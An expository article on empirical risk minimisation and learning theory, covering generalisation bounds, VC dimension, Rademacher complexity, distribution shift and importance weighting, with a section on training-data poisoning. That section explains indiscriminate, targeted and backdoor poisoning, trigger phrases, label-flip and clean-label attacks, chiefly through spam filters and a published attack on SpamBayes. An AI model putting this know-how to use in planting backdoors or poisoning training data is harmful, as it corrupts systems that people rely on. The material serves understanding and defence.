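# Empirical risk minimisation, unrepresentative training data and poisoning

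## Risk, empirical risk and three ways a sample can mislead

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a given set of candidate models, the one that makes the fewest or smallest errors on the training data. It is a central idea of statistical learning theory, which studies when conclusions from a finite set of observations also hold for future observations. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) traces the field to Russia in the 1960s. Much of machine learning today, from spam filters to large language models, uses some form of ERM. A model that fits its training data well can still fail if those data do not closely resemble the data it meets in use, and anyone who can add to or change the training data can cause such a failure deliberately.

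### Definitions

An example is a pair (x, y): an input x, such as the text of an email, and a label y, such as "spam" or "legitimate". The theory assumes that a probability distribution P, the true distribution, generates these pairs. P can have any form, and the learner does not know it. Labels can be partly random, because two people may file the same newsletter differently and labellers make mistakes. The strong assumption is that the n training examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), which means that each one comes from P and none depends on the others.

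A model f turns an input into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ puts a cost on each prediction. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The true risk of a model is its expected loss on a new example from P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Under the 0–1 loss this is just the probability that f errs on the next example. Nobody can compute it without knowing P. The empirical risk, by contrast, is an average over the training examples that anyone holding the data can work out:

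Rₙ(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The hypothesis class H is the set of models the learner chooses from, for instance all filters that add up scores for individual words, or all settings of the weights in a particular neural network. ERM selects the model fₙ in H with the smallest Rₙ. The difference R(fₙ) − Rₙ(fₙ) is the generalisation gap.

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 messages, 100 of which contain an unusual phrase found in none of the others. A filter that misclassifies those 100 and gets everything else right has an empirical risk of 0.01. A filter that gets those 100 right but misclassifies 100 ordinary messages scattered through the set has the same empirical risk. ERM does not distinguish between the two filters, because averaging over examples discards information about where the errors fell.

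### Language models as a case of ERM

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes supervised deep learning, from the standpoint of generalisation, as ERM over sets of neural networks. The description covers language models too. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The usual loss is the log loss, also known as cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability near 1 costs almost nothing, a probability of one half costs about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6. If xᵢ is a stretch of text, zᵢ the token that follows it and q the model's probability, the training objective in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) is

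(1/n) · Σᵢ −log q(zᵢ | xᵢ)

which is an empirical risk. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives the same objective for pretraining, the first stage in the making of a large language model, with the average running over the whole training dataset.

In practice, gradient descent only approximates the minimum. The training program computes the loss on a batch of text, works out which direction to move each weight to lower it, moves the weights a little that way and repeats. It ends at a low value of the loss, but a lower one may exist. Training also uses the log loss as a surrogate. *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (2024) treats it as a surrogate for the 0–1 loss, which counts the positions where the model's most probable token is not the actual one, and uses existing theory to convert a bound on the log loss into a bound on that count.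 Gradient descent needs the surrogate because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, and so gives no direction to move in.

The i.i.d. assumption also fits text badly. Successive stretches of one document overlap, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf cite overlapping windows of a time series as a case where independence fails. Treating whole documents as the independent examples is more plausible, but there are far fewer documents than tokens.

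### Judging a model fixed in advance

Take a model f that somebody has settled on before seeing the data. Its losses on the n examples are then independent random numbers whose mean is R(f), and by the law of large numbers their average Rₙ(f) approaches R(f) as n grows. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963 as a generalisation of an earlier result by Chernoff, gives the speed. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then for any margin t

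Pr(|Rₙ(f) − R(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

With n = 1,000 and a margin of 5 percentage points, the exponent is −2 × 1,000 × 0.0025 = −5. Since 2e⁻⁵ is about 0.0135, the chance that the estimate is off by 5 points or more is at most about 1.4 per cent. If a filter errs on 8 per cent of 1,000 fresh messages, we can reasonably put its true error between 3 and 13 per cent.

Neither P nor the complexity of f appears in the inequality. A network with a billion weights gets the same guarantee as a rule that looks for a single word, provided that nobody used those 1,000 messages in building or selecting it. This is why developers keep a test set apart from the training data. (The log loss has no upper limit, so the inequality applies to it only after some form of capping.)

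A test set large enough to measure the overall error precisely may contain too few rare cases to measure the error on them well. Suppose the company tests a finished filter on 10,000 fresh messages, of which 100 again contain the unusual phrase. At 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points for the error over all the messages. The margin for the error on messages with the phrase is about 14 points, because only 100 examples count towards it.

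### Judging a model chosen because it fits

The same inequality does not apply to the model that ERM selects, as a model that memorises its training set shows. *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, describes a naive spam filter that simply stores every email the user has marked as spam. Such a filter can classify every stored message correctly and still have no basis for classifying a new one.

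Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an exact version. Inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below one half and +1 from one half upwards. The memorising model returns the stored label for any input in the training set and +1 for every other input. Its empirical risk is zero, the lowest possible, so ERM may well select it. A new input will almost never match a stored one, so the model returns +1 and is wrong half the time. Its true risk is therefore 1/2, whatever the size of the training set.

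Hoeffding's inequality does not apply here because it requires the losses to be independent draws with mean R(f). The memorising model takes its answers from the sample, so each training loss is zero by construction. In less obvious cases, selection alone can make the training error misleading. For example, if 1,000 filters each label ten training messages by tossing a coin, any given filter has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does so is about 62 per cent. ERM will then pick such a filter, although its true risk is still one half. The inequality holds for each filter taken singly, but choosing the filter with the lowest training error makes that error an unreliable estimate of its risk.

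Language modelling's version of the memorising model is the empirical next-token distribution, which gives the frequency with which each token followed a given context in the training data. If the hypothesis class contained every possible predictor, this distribution would have the lowest training loss. Using it amounts to reciting the source when a context occurs only once in the training data, and it is undefined for contexts that never occur there. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* studies this distribution.

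A guarantee for ERM therefore has to cover the whole hypothesis class, so that empirical risk is close to true risk for every model in it at once. This property, called uniform convergence, holds only if the class is limited in some way. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) bases the justification of ERM on it: if every model's training error is a good indication of its true risk, it makes sense to choose the model with the smallest training error. The paper also cautions that the guarantee applies before the sample is drawn. It limits the share of possible samples on which training error and true error differ substantially, but does not by itself entail that a particular model chosen from a particular sample probably has a low true error because its training error is low. Confidence intervals present the same difficulty of interpretation. The bound is still correct, and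 a procedure that goes wrong on only a small share δ of samples is still useful.

### What the class cannot express and what the sample leaves open

Limiting the class has a price. Let g be the model in H with the lowest true risk, and let b be the best model of any kind, which statisticians call the Bayes classifier and which gives every input its more probable label. The shortfall of the selected model against the best possible one then splits into two parts:

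R(fₙ) − R(b) = [R(fₙ) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R(b)]

The bracket with g and b is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the choice to rules in the class. The bracket with fₙ and g is the excess risk (many textbooks call it the estimation error), which comes from choosing a rule using only a finite sample. Even b is sometimes wrong if the inputs do not fully determine the labels. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60 per cent of people 1.70 metres tall are male, every rule is wrong at least 40 per cent of the time at that height.

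Suppose that the best conceivable spam filter errs on 1 per cent of mail, the best word-scoring filter on 3 per cent, and the filter that ERM found on 4.5 per cent. The approximation error is then 2 points and the excess risk 1.5 points. More training messages would tend to reduce the excess risk but would not change the approximation error. A richer class of filters could reduce the approximation error, but it would usually increase the excess risk, because more filters would fit the sample by luck. The memorising model is the extreme case. Its class is so rich that the approximation error is zero, but its excess risk is 50 points.

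### Chance, distribution shift and poisoning

So far we have assumed that the sample is drawn from P. Even if this is true, the 100 messages with the unusual phrase can mislead the filter, and they can do so in other ways if the assumption fails.

Chance is the case that the i.i.d. theory covers. If the phrase occurs in 1 per cent of all mail, about 95 per cent of samples of 10,000 messages will contain between 80 and 120 messages with the phrase. Those messages are drawn at random, so most of them might happen to be spam even though the phrase does not indicate spam. The remedy is more data, because a badly misleading sample becomes less likely as n grows.

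Distribution shift is a difference between P and the training distribution, P′, that no attacker caused. Perhaps the company collected its messages in spring, and by autumn the phrase has become the name of a popular product and appears in 20 per cent of mail. A filter that misclassifies only the messages containing the phrase had a risk of 1 per cent in spring and now has a risk of 20 per cent. The way data are selected can also make P′ differ from P, even if nothing changes over time. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that in drug discovery, chemists pick by hand the few compounds they can afford to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample of all compounds. In such cases the law of large numbers still holds for P′, so the empirical risk converges to the model's risk under P′. Ten times as much data of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of that risk, but not of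 the risk under P. Any guarantee about P needs an extra assumption about how far P and P′ differ.

Poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training examples to change what a model learns. The standard description is a mixture:

P′ = (1−ε)P + εQ

With probability 1−ε a training example comes from the true distribution, and with probability ε it comes from Q, a distribution the attacker chooses. Since risk is an average, the risk under the training distribution is (1−ε) times the risk on genuine examples plus ε times the risk on poison. ERM trades one against the other. At ε = 0.01, a filter that fits all the poison has lower training risk than one that gets all of it wrong, if its error rate on genuine mail is less than about one percentage point higher.

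Formally this is another distribution shift, but an attacker picks Q with the model in mind, whereas ordinary mail changes from spring to autumn without regard to the model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the same situation at the level of the dataset, as the union of a clean set and a poisoned set with a given percentage of poison. An attacker who can look through the clean messages and choose which to replace has more power than the mixture formula allows, because the clean messages that remain are no longer a random sample from P.

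The poison rate ε is distinct from the poison count, the number of poisoned examples. In the company's training set, 100 poisoned messages are 1 per cent. In a set of a million they would be 0.01 per cent, and an attacker who needed 1 per cent would have to plant 10,000. A larger training set therefore offers protection only if the attack's success depends on the rate rather than the count.

The poison rate also depends on the unit of counting, as a real attack similar to the example shows. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a widely used filter. In tests with 10,000 training messages, 101 attack emails were enough to make the filter useless to most people. They assumed only that the attacker can send mail on which the victim will later train, which is easy if an organisation retrains every week on everything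 it receives. With 204 attack emails, the poison rate was 2 per cent by messages but over 85 per cent by tokens, because those emails held between six and seven times as many tokens as all the original mail together.

### The aims of poisoning

An attacker may want to raise the model's average error, to make one chosen input fail, or to plant a backdoor. Researchers call attacks with the first aim indiscriminate, untargeted or availability poisoning. In Nelson and colleagues' attack on a spam filter, each email contains a whole English dictionary of 98,568 words. After training on these emails as spam, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and keeps legitimate mail out of the inbox until the user stops using it.

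Targeted poisoning changes how a model handles particular inputs while leaving its overall performance largely intact. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer can send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. A filter trained on that spam will then tend to classify the bid as spam. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) notes that such attacks are harder to detect because overall performance hardly suffers.

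A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Suppose that an attacker wrote all 100 messages with the unusual phrase, and that each is plainly spam but labelled "legitimate". The filter may learn that the phrase marks legitimate mail, and the attacker can then add it to any spam. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), models with backdoors maintain high accuracy on clean samples. If the phrase never occurs in genuine mail, a test set of 1,000 fresh messages from P can estimate the average error very accurately but gives no information about messages with the trigger.

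*Securing AI Systems* (2025) suggests that backdoor poisoning can count as a specialised subset of targeted poisoning, since both concern specific inputs. The two are worth keeping separate because the attacker has to do different things. In targeted poisoning the attacker alters only the training data, and the customer receives the rival's bid exactly as the rival wrote it. A backdoor attacker also needs access to the input at the time of use, to insert the trigger. This resembles what NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls evasion, in which an attacker modifies inputs to change how a finished model classifies them, but evasion involves no tampering with the training data.

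Attackers also differ in what they can alter. In label-flip poisoning, as Cinà and colleagues define it, they change only the labels. In clean-label poisoning, they slightly change the inputs while the labels stay correct, so a person who checks every label by hand will find nothing wrong.

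## Theorems for honest samples

Suppose nobody has tampered with the training data and the examples are independent draws from P. For a finite hypothesis class, uniform convergence then follows from Hoeffding's inequality by a short calculation.

### Finite classes

Let |H| be the number of models in the class. For each of them, the probability that training error and true risk differ by t or more is at most 2 · exp(−2nt²). The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The chance that any model in the class is off by t or more is therefore at most 2|H| · exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

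t = √[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)]

With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, every model in the class has a true risk within t of its empirical risk. *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) calls a sample with this property t-representative.

Suppose that 20 yes-or-no choices fix the design of the company's spam filter, so that there are 2²⁰ possible filters, or about a million. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69, so t = √(17.55/20,000) ≈ 0.030, or about 3 percentage points. A single filter fixed in advance has a margin of 1.4 points at the same confidence, so choosing among a million filters adds only about 1.6 points. The increase is small because the margin depends on the number of filters only through its logarithm. A trillion filters would raise the margin to only 4 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of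 the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many messages.

The formula also holds for the 1,000 coin-tossing filters and their ten training messages. It gives a margin of 0.73, larger than the gap of 0.5 between a training error of zero and a true risk of one half.

A limit on ERM's excess risk follows in three steps. Let g again be the best model in the class. On a representative sample,

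R(fₙ) ≤ Rₙ(fₙ) + t ≤ Rₙ(g) + t ≤ R(g) + 2t

The first and last steps hold because training error and true risk are within t of each other for both models. The middle step holds because ERM chose fₙ, so g cannot have a lower training error. *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (2025) sets out the same chain. In the example, 2t is about 5.9 points. If the best of the million filters errs on 3 per cent of mail, then in at least 95 per cent of samples the one that ERM selects errs on at most 8.9 per cent. If training stops short of the minimum, as gradient descent usually does, the excess training error is added to the limit.

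This guarantee limits only the average error. Messages with the unusual phrase make up 1 per cent of mail, well within the margin, so the selected filter could misclassify every one of them and the guarantee would still hold.

The bound is much tighter if some filter in the class is perfect, since ERM then returns a filter with no training errors. A filter whose true risk exceeds t gets all n training messages right with probability at most (1−t)ⁿ ≤ exp(−nt). The union bound then gives t = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n, which is 0.17 percentage points in the example instead of 5.9. The bound is tighter because a single mistake rules a filter out, whereas without a perfect filter the learner has to compare error rates that all fluctuate with the sample.

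### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

A filter that adds up word scores can use any real numbers as scores, so the class is infinite and the formula above does not apply. But on n given messages, the filters can produce only finitely many patterns of labels, and filters with the same pattern have the same training error. The growth function s(n), which *Phase Retrieval Meets Statistical Learning Theory* (2016) also calls the shatter coefficient, is the largest number of patterns that a class can produce on any n inputs. With two labels, it is at most 2ⁿ.

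One class of rules calls a message spam if a single score reaches some threshold. There are infinitely many thresholds, but they can label n messages with different scores in only n + 1 ways, because the labels depend only on how many messages score below the threshold. One message can receive either label. With two messages, no threshold can label the lower-scoring one spam and the higher-scoring one legitimate. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way (or "shatter"), so this class has VC dimension 1. Filters that add up adjustable scores for k words and compare the total with an adjustable threshold have VC dimension k + 1. The VC dimension can also be much larger than the number of adjustable quantities. The rules "spam if sin(wx) is positive" have only one, w, but their VC dimension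 is infinite.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma connects the two measures. If the VC dimension is d, then for n ≥ d

s(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)ᵈ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. Up to d inputs the number of patterns can double with each new input, but beyond that it grows only as a power of n. For d = 20 and n = 10,000 the logarithm of the growth function is at most 144, whereas the logarithm of 2ⁿ is 6,931.

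The growth function cannot simply replace |H| in the earlier formula, because true risk depends on all possible messages and not only on the n in the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this by imagining a second sample of the same size. If some model's training error is far from its true risk, it is probably also far from the model's error on the second sample. That comparison involves only 2n messages, so the union bound needs to cover at most s(2n) patterns. Their inequality of 1971 is

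Pr(some f in H has |Rₙ(f) − R(f)| > t) ≤ 4 · s(2n) · exp(−nt²/8)

With d = 20 and δ = 0.05, this gives a margin of 36 points for 10,000 messages and 4.5 points for a million. A 36-point margin is almost useless in practice, but the margin shrinks to zero as n grows, for any P.

Later proofs gave better rates through chaining, a technique that groups similar models so that the union bound does not count each one separately. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) lists the standard results for ERM. In the realizable case, where the class contains a perfect model, the true risk of the selected model is at most of the order of (d · ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n. In the agnostic case, where the class need not contain a perfect model, the excess risk is at most of the order of √[(d + ln(1/δ))/n]. Both bounds omit a constant factor that depends on neither the class nor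 P. Halving the excess risk takes roughly twice the data in the realizable case and four times the data in the agnostic case.

### When learning is possible at all

A class is learnable if some method can get within any chosen distance t of the best model in it, with any chosen probability 1−δ, once the sample is large enough. The required sample size may depend on t, δ and the class, but not on P. This is the "probably approximately correct", or PAC, criterion that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. For classification with two labels, the central theorem of the field states that the following are equivalent:

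- the class has finite VC dimension;
- uniform convergence holds for it;
- it is learnable, in either the realizable or the agnostic case;
- every ERM method learns it.

*On computable learning of continuous features* (2021) omits uniform convergence from the list, and *2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (2015) credits the equivalence of uniform convergence and finite VC dimension to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It follows that, with two labels, ERM can learn any class that some other method can learn. The theorem requires, roughly, that the events in its proof have well-defined probabilities. *2 Notes* points out that much of the literature omits this condition, and that without it ERM can fail even on a class of VC dimension 1.

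The theorem has a counterpart, the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no method can learn everything. In the version in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), the learner gets m examples from a set of 2m possible inputs. For any learning method, there is a distribution on which some rule is perfectly accurate but the method has an error of at least 1/10 with probability at least 1/10. To see why, suppose that inputs are drawn uniformly and fair coins decide the correct labels. The learner has seen at most half of the inputs, and any guess on the others is wrong half the time, so its expected error is at least 1/4. This is an average over all labellings, so at least one labelling must give an expected error of at least 1/4. Since the error cannot exceed 1, it must then reach 1/10 with probability at least 1/10. However large m is, a class of infinite VC dimension can label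 some set of 2m inputs in every possible way, so it always contains the bad labelling. No sample size is therefore enough to learn such a class.

The choice of a class is therefore an assumption about the problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* argues that the theory supports a preference for simple classes, but not for simple individual models. A class of smaller VC dimension has a better guarantee, but only of coming close to the best model in that class. If prior knowledge suggests that every model in a small class is poor, the better guarantee is of little use.

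Structural risk minimisation, another of Vapnik's ideas, builds this trade-off into the learning method. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a nested series of classes and divides δ among them. It then selects the model with the lowest sum of training error and margin. Suppose the company has three nested classes of 2²⁰, 2²⁰⁰ and 2²⁰⁰⁰ filters, whose best training errors on 10,000 messages are 8, 2 and 0 per cent. With a third of δ = 0.05 for each class, the margins are 3.1, 8.5 and 26.4 points, and the sums are 11.1, 10.5 and 26.4 per cent. Structural risk minimisation selects the filter from the middle class, whereas plain ERM over the largest class would select the one with no training errors. In practice, developers more often add a penalty for large weights to the training loss, for a similar purpose.

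### Rademacher complexity and stability

The VC dimension describes the worst arrangement of inputs that anyone could find, even if nothing like it occurs in the data. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well a class can fit random noise on the inputs at hand. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be the results of n fair coin tosses, each +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of the losses is

Rad = E[ max over f in H of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ]

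where the expectation is over the coin tosses. It is 0 for a class with a single model. Under the 0–1 loss it is 1/2 for a class that can produce every pattern of labels on the sample. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1−δ, every model in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2 · Rad + 3 · √[ln(2/δ)/(2n)]

When Rad = 1/2, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the bound is vacuous. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, recall that deep networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, which puts their Rad close to 1/2.

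Because Rademacher complexity depends on the actual data, it can give a much tighter bound than the VC dimension. Filters that score 100,000 words have a VC dimension of 100,001, so VC theory gives no guarantee with 10,000 training messages. But if those messages are all copies of 50 templates, the filters can produce at most 2⁵⁰ patterns on them, 2 · Rad is at most about 0.083, and the gap between true and training error is at most about 12 points. Rademacher complexity also applies directly to losses that take a range of values, such as a capped log loss, while the VC dimension is defined for two labels. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) distinguishes the complexity under a particular distribution from the worst case over all distributions, and only the worst case suits a guarantee that does not depend on P.

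Algorithmic stability is a property of the learning method, not the hypothesis class. A method is β-stable if replacing one training example with another never changes the resulting model's loss on any input by more than β. Its expected generalisation gap is then at most β. This is because a training example and a fresh example from P are independent draws from the same distribution, so they differ only in that the model was trained on one and not the other. Stability limits the effect of swapping them to β. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff developed bounds of this kind in 2002, including versions that hold with high probability.

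The memorising model is as unstable as possible. Replacing a stored example labelled −1 changes the answer for that input to +1 and raises the loss there from 0 to 1. ERM with a penalty λ on the squared size of the weights is much more stable. For suitable convex losses, its β is of order 1/(λn), which goes to zero as the sample grows, even if the class is too rich for VC theory. A low β does not make a model accurate, since a filter that calls everything legitimate is perfectly stable. Stability also limits the effect of tampering, because someone who replaces k examples can change the loss on any input by at most kβ.

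### Is ERM the best learner?

With two labels, ERM learns every learnable class, but other methods sometimes need fewer examples. The table compares the worst-case excess risk of ERM with the lowest that any method can achieve. It leaves out constant factors and, in the middle row, some smaller terms. Here τ is the true risk of the best model in the class.

| Best model in the class | ERM | Best possible method |
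|---|---|---|
| Perfect (τ = 0) | (d · ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n | (d + ln(1/δ))/n |
| True risk τ | √[τ(d · ln(1/τ) + ln(1/δ))/n] | √[τ(d + ln(1/δ))/n] |
| No assumption about τ | √[(d + ln(1/δ))/n] | the same |

The realizable case was open for decades. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed the logarithmic factor with a majority vote of ERM classifiers trained on carefully chosen, overlapping parts of the data. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) reports that this takes roughly n to the power 0.79 voters, or about 1,500 for 10,000 examples, and proves that bagging, a common technique that trains each voter on a random resample of the data, is also optimal. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, showed that three voters, each trained on a separate third of the sample, are enough for the best possible expected error, which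 a single ERM classifier provably cannot attain. They conjectured that the same holds for the high-probability bound, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved it in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, and the proof shows that classifiers trained on separate data seldom err on the same examples.

A vote can beat ERM because its result need not belong to the class. ERM is a proper learner, which means it always returns a member of H, and for some classes no proper learner can avoid the logarithmic factor. For other classes, a well-chosen ERM method avoids it. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* that this is true of the support vector machine, which picks the linear rule that separates the two labels by the widest margin. The word-scoring filters are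 linear rules of this kind. How ERM breaks ties between models with the same training error can therefore affect how much data it needs. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has a related result for models that generate a chain of reasoning step by step. If a learner chooses randomly among the models that fit the data, the number of examples it needs can grow with the logarithm of the chain's maximum length, while the number an optimal learner needs does not depend on length.

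In the agnostic case, ERM looks optimal if one considers only d, n and δ. Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2024 that when τ is also considered, ERM and every other proper learner can be worse than the lower bound by a factor of √ln(1/τ). Their proof uses a class in which every rule outputs −1 on exactly d inputs, although the correct label is always +1. A proper learner therefore has to choose d inputs to get wrong and can only guess from the sample which ones are rarest, whereas an improper learner could output +1 on every input. Hanneke and colleagues also gave an improper method that avoids the factor except when τ is very small. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives a method that matches the lower bound for every τ.

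These results give a company little reason to abandon ERM. If the best filter errs on 3 per cent of mail, √ln(1/τ) is about 1.9. The bound of Mathiasen and colleagues has a constant of 700 million, so even with a VC dimension of 1 and a perfect model in the class, it drops below 1 only after about 2.8 billion examples. Their method, as stated, also assigns a direction to every edge of a cube with 2ⁿ corners, which nobody could compute for 10,000 messages. The results establish how the error scales with sample size in the worst case, but it may fall much faster for a particular P, as it does in both experiments and theorems cited in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025).

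Extra assumptions about the labels can also reduce the number of examples needed. Ben-David and colleagues assume that the input fully determines the label, but allow the correct rule to lie outside the class. If any two rules in the class disagree on at most K inputs, the number of examples needed for an excess risk of t grows as 1/t, as in the realizable case, rather than as 1/t². Their method combines ERM with memorisation, which is safe here because a stored label is always correct.

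### What the theorems assume

Every bound in this section requires the hypothesis class, or the nested series of classes, to be fixed before anyone looks at the training data. A developer who tries one class, dislikes the result and moves to another has in effect used a larger class. The bounds also require a known upper limit on the loss, or some substitute for one, and those on ERM's excess risk assume that training gets close to the minimum empirical risk. With two labels, a class is learnable exactly when ERM can learn it. Bousquet and colleagues note that with infinitely many labels, some classes can be learned only by improper methods.

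The theorems' most important assumption is that the sample is drawn i.i.d. from P. Hoeffding's inequality depends on this assumption. So do Vapnik and Chervonenkis's imaginary second sample and the swap in the stability argument, which both require training and future examples to be interchangeable. If the sample is drawn i.i.d. from P′ instead, the same bounds apply only to the risk under P′.

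## Theorems for training data from a different distribution

Suppose the company collects most of its training messages at its head office, where nearly everyone writes in English. Messages in Portuguese make up 1 per cent of the training data but 10 per cent of the mail that the filter will handle. Within each language the training messages are typical, so P′ differs from P only in its mix of languages. That difference is enough to make ERM select the wrong filter, and collecting more messages in the same way does not help.

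### More data from P′

Take two filters with the following error rates.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on English messages | 2% | 3% |
| Error on Portuguese messages | 60% | 10% |
| Risk under P′ (1% Portuguese) | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Risk under P (10% Portuguese) | 7.8% | 3.7% |

Filter A's risk under P′ is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 60 ≈ 2.6 per cent, and its risk under P is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8 per cent.

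R′ denotes the risk under P′. The bound on ERM's excess risk for honest samples applies to R′, so as n grows, the selected model's R′ approaches the lowest in the class. If the company is choosing between these two filters, the one with the lowest R′ is filter A. Assuming that the two filters err independently within each language, ERM picks the better filter, B, in about a quarter of samples of 1,000 messages, about 2 per cent of samples of 10,000, and practically never in samples of 100,000.

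An important exception can arise under covariate shift, where the inputs have a different distribution in training and in use but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Lecture 3*, from a university course (Tian, 2024), gives a short argument for the log loss. At any input, the expected log loss is lowest for a model that assigns the true label probabilities. If some model in the class does this at every input, it has the lowest risk under P, under P′ and under any other mix of inputs. Similarly, a filter that was the best in the class on both languages would be the best for any mix of them. The conflict between A and B arises because neither filter is better on both. Even if the class contains a correct model, the sample contains few Portuguese messages from which to find it.

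### The total variation bound

The total variation distance between P and P′ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event:

TV = max over events E of |P(E) − P′(E)|

The total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcomes in common. In the example it is 0.09, because the probability that the message is in Portuguese is 0.10 under P and 0.01 under P′, and no other event's probability differs by more.

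For any loss between 0 and 1, the two risks of a model differ by at most TV. To prove this, write z for an example (x, y) and subtract one risk from the other:

R(f) − R′(f) = Σ [P(z) − P′(z)] · ℓ(f, z)

The sum runs over all possible examples (for continuous inputs it becomes an integral). Dropping the terms where P(z) is smaller than P′(z) cannot decrease the sum, since those terms are negative or zero. The loss is at most 1, so the remaining sum is at most the total of P(z) − P′(z) over the examples that are more probable under P. If E is the set of those examples, this total equals P(E) − P′(E), which is at most TV. Swapping P and P′ gives the same bound in the other direction.

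Filter A's risk is 2.6 per cent under P′, so its risk under P is at most 11.6 per cent. Its actual risk under P is 7.8 per cent. A filter that got every English message right and every Portuguese one wrong would have a risk of 1 per cent under P′ and 10 per cent under P. The difference is 9 percentage points, the most the bound allows, so no smaller bound on the difference can hold for all filters.

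Combining this with uniform convergence gives a guarantee for ERM. Let g be the best model in the class for P. Then

R(fₙ) ≤ R′(fₙ) + TV ≤ R′(g) + 2t + TV ≤ R(g) + 2t + 2TV

More data reduces t but does not change 2TV, which is 18 points here. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version that separates changes in the inputs from changes in the labels. It adds twice the total variation distance between the two input distributions to twice the average difference between the two labelling rules.

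### Rare inputs

The total variation bound, like the guarantees for honest samples, limits only the average error. If a group makes up a share p of the training distribution, it contributes p times its error rate to R′. Its error rate can therefore be as high as R′/p, or 100 per cent if R′/p exceeds 1. For Portuguese messages in training, p is 0.01 and R′ is 0.026, so no error rate is ruled out. A filter could misclassify every Portuguese message and still have a risk of 2.6 per cent under P′ if its error rate on English were about 1.6 per cent.

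To rule out an error rate above 10 per cent on Portuguese messages, the company would need a risk under P′ of at most 0.1 per cent. For a kind of message that occurs once in 100,000, the same guarantee would require a risk of at most one in a million. Rare inputs are therefore a natural target for poisoning.

### Importance weighting

If the company knows how the two distributions differ, it can count some training messages more than others. The importance weight of an example is w(z) = P(z)/P′(z). A Portuguese message gets the weight 0.10/0.01 = 10 and an English one 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91. Weighted ERM then minimises

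(1/n) · Σᵢ w(zᵢ) · ℓ(f, zᵢ)

On average over samples from P′, this equals the risk under P, because P′(z) cancels:

Σ P′(z) · [P(z)/P′(z)] · ℓ(f, z) = Σ P(z) · ℓ(f, z) = R(f)

The expected value is 7.8 per cent for filter A and 3.7 per cent for filter B, so with enough data weighted ERM chooses B.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. The usual measure of this is the second moment of the weights under P′, which in the example is 0.01 × 10² + 0.99 × 0.91² ≈ 1.82. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, about 55 per cent of n. If the random variation in the losses were the same for every message, 10,000 weighted messages would be about as informative as 5,500 drawn from P.

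The loss of precision is greater for a filter whose errors fall mainly on the heavily weighted messages. Filter A errs on 60 per cent of Portuguese messages, and each of those errors counts ten times. Calculating the variance directly shows that 10,000 weighted messages estimate its risk under P only about as precisely as 1,200 messages from P would.

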